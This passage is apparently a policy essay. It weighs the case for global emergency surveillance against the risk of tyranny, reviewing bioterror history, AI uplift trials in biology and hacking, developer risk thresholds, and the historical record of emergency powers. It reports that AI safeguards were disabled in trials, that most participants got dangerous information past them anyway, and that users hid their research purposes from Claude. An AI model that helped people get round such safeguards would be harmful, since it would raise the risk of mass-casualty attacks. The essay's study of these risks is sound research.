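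Robin Hanson, like Caplan an economist at George Mason, questions how much there is to prevent. The university is known for its sceptics of government, so the agreement among these four critics is weaker evidence than if they had worked far apart. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who found that the most powerful weapons had become vastly more lethal, but that a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear bomb had about the same lethality per dollar. One reader objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to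 build. A flat trend would also offer limited reassurance if the danger comes from a sudden discovery.

Hanson also criticizes Bostrom's method. Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government because he considers them well known, but Hanson argues that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits should look just as hard for unfamiliar harms. He also worries that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy, since people may find it very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely ones that call for less. He would rather improve institutions so that people get more of the benefits of government without the harms.

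The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe even if Bostrom is right about technology. To stay in control, such a state would want better weapons and more powerful AI than anyone else, so it would have reason to seek the inventions it was supposed to prevent. It might also suppress useful inventions, including some that could protect people, if they made other groups rich enough to challenge it. The essayist adds that governments often fail to solve problems they have the power to solve. Many subsidize fossil fuels, for example, although they know the harm. This argument is about a state that controls everyone, and the essayist allows that modest international policing of the riskiest technologies could be worthwhile.

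The essayist instead proposes faster invention on many fronts, so that protective technologies arrive in time. A simple version of Bostrom's urn suggests that this helps only a little. Suppose the urn contains 100 inventions, including one deadly one and its antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the antidote comes before the deadly invention half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes earlier or in the same batch about 55 per cent of the time. With five deadly inventions, each with its own antidote, and ten drawn at a time, the chance that all five antidotes arrive in time is only about 5 per cent. Faster progress would also shorten the wait for a late antidote, but that helps only if civilization can survive the wait.

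### How a body with a short list could be captured

Bostrom concedes that a world government could be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. He adds that such a remote institution could drift away from the public interest even without a takeover. Together, the critics' arguments suggest how an emergency-only power could fail in these ways even if nobody set out to create a tyranny.

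The process could begin with hiring. Many people would join the body to prevent catastrophes, but every ambitious group would also want its own people inside, whether or not it cared about catastrophes. If one powerful country founded the body, many of the first officers would probably come from that country's security services, because they would already be trained. Borders points out that even a wise leader eventually has to hand power to someone else. Voters who struggle to follow their own government would have little idea who these officers were.

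The officers would then either decide what counts as an emergency or supply the evidence to those who do. They often couldn't publish that evidence, since it might teach other people how to make the weapon. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a foiled plot from an invented one, because no attack happens in either case. Even honest officers would have reason to exaggerate, since millions could die if they missed a real attack, while a false alarm would usually do them little harm. Bostrom mentions that a frightened government might imprison anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Up to 99 of every 100 prisoners could be innocent, and the choice of indicators would largely determine who was imprisoned.

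Some of those indicators would pick out dissenters even if nobody meant them to. A person planning an attack might encrypt messages, avoid cameras and move to a country with weak inspections, but so might a journalist investigating the body. Its officers could also sincerely regard people campaigning to abolish it as dangerous, because they would believe the campaign made an attack more likely.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent a global surveillance state. That is 1.2 billion people, or 150,000 for each of the 8,000 in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would want to destroy civilization. Almost none of the people found in a search for those hostile to the state would therefore want to destroy civilization. If the state killed all its opponents, it would cause devastation on the scale that Bostrom wants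 to prevent.

Once officers of a global enforcement body treat their opponents as a security threat, they can keep those opponents out of the courts and committees that oversee it, and choose successors who share their own views. The Nazis did something similar in Germany after 1933, but foreign armies defeated them. If a global body had disarmed every country, no foreign army could defeat it.

Many would-be dictators need a foreign enemy to justify their powers, and a reader of Caplan's 2005 post on Econlib argued that a world government would therefore be less prone to dictatorship. But a body created to find hidden mass murderers would always have an enemy it could cite instead. Supporters could make the body harder to take over by rotating staff and asking outside judges to confirm each emergency, but a judge with only a few hours may have to rely on the officers' account of the evidence.

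### A break-even comparison

Since both dangers are uncertain, one can ask how much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting in return for protection. The power is worth having if:

*chance of catastrophe × share prevented × loss from catastrophe > added chance of lasting tyranny × loss from tyranny*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and that the power would halve it to 5 per cent. If a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the power is worth having as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than five percentage points. If tyranny would be ten times worse, the limit is half a percentage point.

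| Chance of catastrophe | Share prevented | Limit on added tyranny risk if the losses are equal | Limit if tyranny is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | half | 0.5 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 10 per cent | half | 5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | nine tenths | 9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | nine tenths | 45 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

Hanson would argue for a row near the top, since he doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. Caplan would too; he wrote in 2008 that nuclear war was the only threat in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that gave him pause. Huemer's view fits a row near the bottom, because he expects that one person will eventually be able to kill everyone.

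Lerner and *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* mainly dispute the share of the danger that the power would prevent, and the essay says this share could even be negative. People who prefer defences and supply controls would start from a lower chance of catastrophe, because the power should get credit only for reducing the danger those measures leave. If those measures cut the chance from 10 to 4 per cent and the power prevented half of the remaining danger, the limits would fall to 2 and 0.2 per cent.

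Caplan's estimates imply that a single world government would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny, compared with a world of independent countries, which is five times the 5 per cent limit. But his estimates cover a thousand years, and the chance of catastrophe over that period could be far higher than 10 per cent. If it were 60 per cent and a world government halved it, the limit would be 30 per cent with equal losses, and the added risk of tyranny would be below it. If tyranny were ten times worse than catastrophe, the limit would be 3 per cent, and the added risk would be far above it. Supporters of an emergency-only power would also argue that it would be safer than the full world government to which Caplan's 25 per cent applies.

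To keep the added risk below 5 per cent over a century, the chance of a global enforcement body leading to a lasting tyranny would have to stay below about one in 2,000 each year. For the 0.5 per cent limit, it would have to stay below about one in 20,000. Nobody has run such a body, so there is no direct evidence that anyone could meet either standard.

How the losses compare depends on the catastrophe. After a plague that killed 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors could probably rebuild within a few generations, whereas a tyranny that lasted a thousand years would harm dozens of generations, so a reasonable guess is that the tyranny would be ten times worse. If the catastrophe were extinction, tyranny would probably be the smaller loss, because people may eventually get rid of it. The nanotechnology chapter is more pessimistic and counts a permanently enslaved world as a terminal catastrophe.

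### Catastrophe as a route to tyranny

Catastrophe and tyranny, which the comparison so far treats as separate, could each lead to the other. The nanotechnology chapter says that war and dictatorship are closely related, and that attempts to prevent one may bring about the other. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the easy nukes story, the survivors end up in a police state. Frightened people have often accepted harsh rulers who promised to restore order. A body that prevents a catastrophe would also prevent any tyranny that would have followed it.

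Suppose that one catastrophe in five would lead to a lasting tyranny. On the earlier figures, the power lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, so it would also lower the risk of tyranny by one point. The limit on the tyranny risk that the power itself creates would then rise from 5 to 6 per cent if the two losses are equal, and from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent if tyranny is ten times worse. People who fear tyranny most therefore have the most reason to take this reply seriously. If the power itself created less than one percentage point of tyranny risk, it would make tyranny less likely overall.

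Bostrom also argues that a well-intentioned system designed in a calm period might make tyranny less likely by taking the place of a more dangerous one that would otherwise be built in a crisis. Its designers would have time to debate and test safeguards, which few people would demand after the loss of several cities. Caplan would probably reply that the crisis may never come. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that moderation and inaction are underrated, and observes that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the last century grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. That lesson fits slow problems such as poverty better than a single release that could kill billions.

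A system built in calm times would also remain in place during a panic. Bostrom quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone might later misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if safeguards designed in calm times still hold when people are frightened.

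## How much harm small groups can do, and how fast that is changing

Hanson complained that he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and much of the case for global prevention does depend on technologies that have not been invented. The existing evidence separately covers how many people want to cause mass death and how many could. The earlier calculation of attack rates assumed that specialists are as likely as anyone else to want to kill. If they are less likely, the true rate is lower today, but it could rise very quickly once attackers no longer need specialist skills.

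### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that recruited the virologist Seiichi Endo, had a motive for mass violence and the money to pursue it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later tried to start one. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

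Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons apparently hurt nobody. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton draw on interviews with cult members, some on death row, and estimate that the cult made about 450 tonnes of a liquid that should have contained a deadly toxin. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of anything. Even if it had, its members would still have struggled to grow the organism, avoid infecting themselves and spread it to others.

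The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, though later counts give fourteen deaths. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who thinks a trained chemist can follow a recipe but a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

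The Japanese police had a chance to stop the cult earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul-smelling substance that fell around one of its buildings, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. By then, cult members had murdered several people. The police had not used the evidence they already had, though more surveillance might have helped. Bleek concludes that a firm response to a group's early crimes may prevent worse ones later.

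The second major case probably involved one man. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to American news organizations and senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts at least four letters and 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence institute, had acted alone. He had killed himself in 2008, so the case against him was never tested in court. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from.

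Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the letters could harm only people who came into contact with the spores. The sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible, since the letters to news organizations told readers to take penicillin. If Ivins did send them, controls on supplies would not have stopped him, because he had access to the material through his job. Investigators may also be slow to identify an attacker. In this case, up to 30 of them worked full-time and the team interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses, but the investigation did not close until more than eight years after the attacks.

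By Bleek's count, these are the only two known cases in which someone other than a state tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. Terrorism databases include a few dozen smaller biological attacks since 1970, which together killed very few people. The record so far therefore supports Hanson. The 11 September attacks killed hundreds of times as many people as the anthrax letters.

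It is weaker evidence of how many specialists want to kill. Endo and Ivins were both trained specialists. If two million people had comparable training during those decades, two attackers would be one in a million, about the rate Bostrom guessed for the whole population. If only 60,000 people had it, the rate would be one in 30,000. Nobody has a good count, and even with one, two cases would be too few for a reliable rate.

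### Ability without training

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that skill and murderous intent seldom occur together. He thinks that anyone now able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to learn how. He fears that AI will supply the missing skill by coaching an average person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer.

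An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 30,000 specialists have the ability and that one in ten million of them is willing to use it, compared with one in a million among the public. On average, the specialists would include 0.003 willing attackers. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million ordinary people, they would include an average of 30. The number of willing attackers would have grown ten thousandfold while the number of able people grew a thousandfold.

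AI could also increase the harm that existing specialists can do, which would be dangerous even if AI never helped a beginner. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, in which case they could spread without limit. Scientists wrote in a 2024 report that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might do so much sooner.

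In 2023, sceptics said that AI models gave people no information they could not find with a search engine. Amodei replies that much practical know-how was never online, and that by the end of that year models were clearly helping with some steps. Sceptics then said that models could help with theory but not with an actual weapon. Amodei answers that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

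Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons even if they can. A pathogen may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. The months of careful work may also take more patience than most of them have. Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and some terrorists, like the 11 September hijackers, are very patient. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out, but he expects the risk to add up over millions of people and several years.

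He also quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put enormous destructive power within reach of individuals. A quarter of a century later, no small group is known to have released an engineered contagious pathogen. Joy gave no date, so this does not refute him, but it is a reason to ask what has held people back.

Sceptics answer that an attacker needs practical skill, the right materials and an organization that can keep working after repeated failures. Scientists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. People learn it through practice, often beside someone who already has it, and cannot fully put it into words. Aum had money and people but too little of this skill. If lack of it is still the main obstacle, a model that answers written questions perfectly may not help a beginner very much.

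### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

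Using a harmless virus, the participants worked through five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no training, and had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

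Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, against five of the 76 without it. The results were far below what anyone had expected:

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8 per cent | 40.4 per cent |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0 per cent | 27.0 per cent |
| Observed | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

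With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction in success and the doubling that Amodei mentions, but not the tripling, although his figures come from different tests.

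People with AI also got further before they failed. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a finished virus.

The details complicate both sides' arguments. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that people learn laboratory work by watching it. But experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI did it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for it. Better models could correct these mistakes even if people's laboratory skills did not improve.

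In the group without AI, about one beginner in fifteen completed the central tasks within 156 hours, without a teacher. This suggests that some motivated beginners can learn the basic techniques from the internet alone. It does not mean that one person in fifteen could make a weapon, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project.

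AI helped much more in a study that required no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better on their own, so the beginners weren't using them as effectively as possible. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

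Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 probably has more to do with the difference between answering written questions and doing laboratory work than with better AI. The two figures measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, a developer that tests its models only on written questions will probably overestimate how much they help a beginner in the laboratory. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial with human participants. Anthropic had asked groups of eight to ten people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which tested planning rather than laboratory skill.

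### What developers report about newer models

No published laboratory trial has repeated this experiment with 2026 models, so the main evidence about them comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic issued its 2025 warning about Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with only basic scientific training.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could give significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 if it could do so with new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it had also decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced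 attackers.

The result depends partly on where the company sets its threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it now covers only models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder for a model to meet.

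These judgements give more reason to worry about capable teams than about lone beginners. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. That is roughly what one would expect from the laboratory trial. If AI mainly helps people who are already skilled, the number of possible attackers will grow more slowly than Amodei fears, but each could do more harm.

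The first suspicious uses that Anthropic has described also involve skilled people. In September 2026 the company said it had banned working scientists for using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic described five cases but could not say that any of the scientists intended harm. One wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system, and there were signs that the work was for a military research body, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic says the users hid the purpose of their research. Such work may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a company may be unable to tell which even if it can read the conversation.

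### Attacks on computers

AI has advanced faster in hacking, where a model can do the work without a person to carry out physical steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can take over a simulated company network, which requires a long series of steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole series, which it did in some of its attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so this doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded one. In May the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every few months.

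In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A small group with unrestricted access to such a model might carry out attacks that previously took a team of experts, so the harm small groups can do with cyberattacks has probably grown already.

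It is much harder to see how a cyberattack would devastate civilization. One of the most expensive so far was NotPetya, a destructive program that spread by itself in 2017 and that the American and British governments blame on the Russian military. An American government estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, roughly 0.01 per cent of world output that year. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a lasting loss of more than half of world output.

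Malicious software can spread much faster than a biological virus, but it is easier to contain because people can disconnect their machines, install a fix and restore their files from copies. Most criminals who break into computers also want money, so they need the economy to keep working. The main exception would be an attack that damaged equipment and kept electricity or water off across a large region for months, which could kill a great many people. A cyberattack could also make a biological attack easier if it let someone steal an AI model and run it without safeguards. The recent results in hacking are therefore a good reason to protect power grids and AI companies, but they add only a little to the case for policing everyone.

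### How long controls on access last

A developer can keep a model's most dangerous capabilities from the public as long as it controls the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This approach works only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

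The best published AI models trail the best closed ones by months, according to measurements by the research organization Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Controls on access therefore mostly delay the spread of a capability. If the lag is eight months, a capability that one company restricts in January could be freely available by September. Most governments could not respond that quickly. The new American rules on DNA orders, for example, allow almost a year before they take full effect.

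The lag may be somewhat longer for dangerous capabilities than for general ones. A developer can leave risky biology out of a model's training data, and published models sometimes do better on standard tests than in difficult practical work. Large models also need expensive hardware to run, though a group like Aum could easily afford to rent it. But none of this would permanently keep a capability from small groups unless every leading developer agreed not to publish it.

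Technology may also start to change faster. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, including new weapons of mass destruction. Progress would be slower in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, which may include much of biology. People and institutions would not speed up to match. If technology developed ten times faster, the several years of warning that Bostrom thought governments might sometimes get would shrink to a few months.

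### Results that would change minds

A larger trial with current models could resolve much of the uncertainty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate without AI, each group would need at least 250 people. The researchers should disable the models' safeguards, train participants properly in using AI and give them longer than eight weeks. If those with AI still did no better, people who share Amodei's fears should conclude that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle, at least for now.

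Sceptics should change their minds if beginners with AI complete a whole project, including setting up the laboratory and obtaining the materials, several times as often as beginners without it. Automated laboratories could also raise beginners' success rate without making them more skilful. If customers could send instructions over the internet for robots to carry out, they would no longer need practical laboratory skills, so the laboratory's checks on its customers would matter a great deal.

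Evidence about motive will accumulate more slowly. Amodei's "best objection" would lose most of its force if AI companies found many users who clearly wanted to kill on a large scale, and would become much stronger if capable models were freely available for decades and nobody tried to use them for this. A few years without such an attack would prove little, because even if attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first five.

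## Whether emergency powers stay dormant: the record of states and international bodies

Even if small groups become far more destructive, an emergency-only power is a good answer only if the people who hold it use it rarely and stop when each emergency ends. States have given their rulers emergency powers since the Roman Republic, and several international organizations have taken them in recent decades, so there is a long record of which limits held.

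### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic split its highest office between two consuls, who could block each other. Deadlock could be fatal during an invasion, so the Romans sometimes appointed one man as dictator. He could not appoint himself. The Senate normally asked for a dictator, and a consul named him for a single task, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election while the consuls were away. He had to step down when the task was done, or after six months at the latest. In the most famous case, which may be partly legend, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an army that had trapped a consul, and resigned after about two weeks.

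The Romans appointed dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, and none of them made himself a permanent ruler. They then appointed none for 120 years. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after capturing Rome with his own army. Both consuls were dead, so a temporary official put through a law making Sulla dictator with no time limit and the task of rewriting the constitution. His men killed hundreds of his opponents before he retired. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC to run elections. He was later appointed for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him a few weeks later, and Rome abolished the office.

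A six-month limit works only if somebody can make the dictator leave. By Sulla's time, the army had changed more than the rules had. Early dictators led citizens called up for one campaign, who had farms to go back to. Sulla's soldiers looked to him for pay and land and were willing to march on Rome for him.

*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, describes two models of emergency power. In the first, based on the Roman office, one authority declares the emergency and another exercises the powers, which exist only to restore the normal order. In the newer legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary law that gives the government extra powers, and then monitors their use. Ferejohn and Pasquino thought that established democracies had largely moved to the legislative model. Under that model, the law can easily outlast the emergency.

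### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's constitution of 1919 left out most of the Roman safeguards. Under Article 48, the president could take whatever measures he considered necessary to restore public safety and order, use the army, and suspend seven basic rights. He also decided whether there was an emergency, and the powers had no time limit. Parliament could cancel his measures by a simple majority, but he could dissolve parliament under another article.

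These two articles came into conflict in July 1930. Parliament rejected the government's budget, and President Hindenburg imposed it by decree. When parliament cancelled the decree, he dissolved parliament and issued a new version. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. In 1932 Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees, while parliament passed five laws.

Hitler therefore took over a country that was already used to rule by decree. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and the regime kept it in force until 1945. In March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament's consent. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then only Hitler's own deputies were left to vote on renewing it.

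Later constitutions took account of some of this. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a survey by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, no emergency provisions from before 1950 explicitly stopped a government from dissolving parliament during an emergency, but by 2017, 15 per cent did.

### Making each renewal harder

An expiry date achieves little if the same majority can keep extending it. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed a remedy he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". The government could act alone for a week or two. After that it would need parliament's consent, by a larger majority for each extension. The table applies his percentages to an imaginary council of fifteen countries that oversees a global enforcement body.

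| Stage of the emergency | Share of votes needed | Votes in a council of 15 | Members who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None |
| Next two or three months | More than half | 8 | 8 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 9 | 7 |
| Two months after that | 70 per cent | 11 | 5 |
| Every later renewal | 80 per cent | 12 | 4 |

The rule allows a quick start and lets an ever smaller minority end the emergency. It would work best against a government that tries to keep its emergency powers after most people have stopped being afraid, and much less well while they are still afraid. France, for example, declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and in July 2016, after a lorry attack in Nice, the National Assembly extended it by 489 votes to 26. The emergency lasted nearly two years, and parliament then wrote several of the emergency powers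 into ordinary law.

The vote on the Enabling Act shows another weakness of supermajority rules. The Act passed by 444 to 94, or 83 per cent of the votes, which would have satisfied even Ackerman's last stage. But the regime had arrested or driven into hiding many of the deputies who would have voted against the Act. Of all 647 members, only 69 per cent voted in favour. A supermajority should therefore be a share of all members, including those who cannot attend.

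Governments can also avoid it by using a different law. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which parliament can extend an emergency once by an ordinary majority but needs a 60 per cent majority for each further extension. When COVID-19 broke out, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. A minister could renew the declaration every month without a vote, and it stayed in force for just over two years.

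Other lawyers, including Tribe and Gudridge (2004) in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, argue against the idea that a country in grave danger should suspend its constitution, even temporarily. For a global body, their objection would favour permanent rules that also apply in a crisis over a separate set of powers that someone can switch on.

### How often governments break the rules

Examples like Weimar are memorable because they ended badly, so they are weak evidence of how emergencies usually go. Bjørnskov and Voigt have studied this most systematically. For *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* they coded 351 past and present constitutions and built an index from six features: who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it, what grounds are acceptable, and whether the government can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the press or seize property. The index runs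 from 0, for the tightest possible limits, to 1, for no effective limits.

About 90 per cent of countries now have emergency provisions in their constitutions, and they hardly ever give them up. Seventeen countries have dropped theirs, and all but Austria have brought them back. The average score is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies, so the text of a constitution is apparently a poor guide to how free the country is. Safeguards have become more common, but many constitutions still lack them. The share that set a time limit and require the legislature to approve extensions rose from just under 19 per cent in 1979 to 36 per cent in 2017.

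Governments do not always obey constitutional limits on emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 of them unlawful, about one in seven. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke the rules while it lasted, or kept it going beyond the permitted time. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies than in democracies. A 2024 version of the paper found that political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

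Requiring more approvals may not always make an emergency power safer. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Governments may skip a step that they find too slow, or each extra step may just be one more rule to break. But loosening the rules does not solve the problem. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that more permissive provisions went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic, when 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency at the same time. More surprisingly, the risk was also higher where the rule of law was better, and this time democracies broke the rules more than non-democracies.

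An unlawful emergency usually falls far short of dictatorship. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) followed 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries soon returned to their earlier level of civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and some countries may never have recovered. *State of Emergency*, the book that contains this study, gives Turkey as an example. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan used a state of emergency to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution in his own favour.

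Evidence from natural disasters between 1990 and 2011 gives little support to the argument that such dangers are worth accepting because strong powers save lives. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. This is a correlation, and governments that want such powers may also be bad at disaster relief. The evidence also comes from events such as floods and earthquakes, where nobody has to find a hidden attacker.

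### When international bodies take emergency powers

Most international organizations have no rules for emergencies. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes how some have nevertheless suddenly exceeded their legal limits in a crisis, intruded on the rights of states or individuals, and defended this as necessary. The European Central Bank did so when it supported indebted governments during the euro crisis and demanded austerity in return, although the European treaties forbid it to lend to governments. His book *Emergency powers of international organizations* follows six cases at the UN Security Council, the European Union and the World Health Organization. In some cases the new powers became permanent, and in others the organization had to scale them back.

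The Security Council did both after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then it had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, but that month it ordered every country to outlaw the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date. In 2004 it legislated again, with Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Some governments protested that the UN Charter did not let fifteen countries make laws for all the others. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, a summary of his book for E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen writes that supporters dismissed such objections as "legal niceties" and that the practice became normal. Resolution 1540 began as an emergency power and the Council never gave it up, though it seems mild compared with a global enforcement body.

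A committee of the UN Security Council's members could put a suspected terrorist on a sanctions list, and every country then had to freeze that person's money and refuse them entry. The committee did not have to show the person any evidence, and the person had no court to appeal to. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian on the list, lived in the Canadian embassy in Sudan for more than a year because he could not get home. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared his position to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*.

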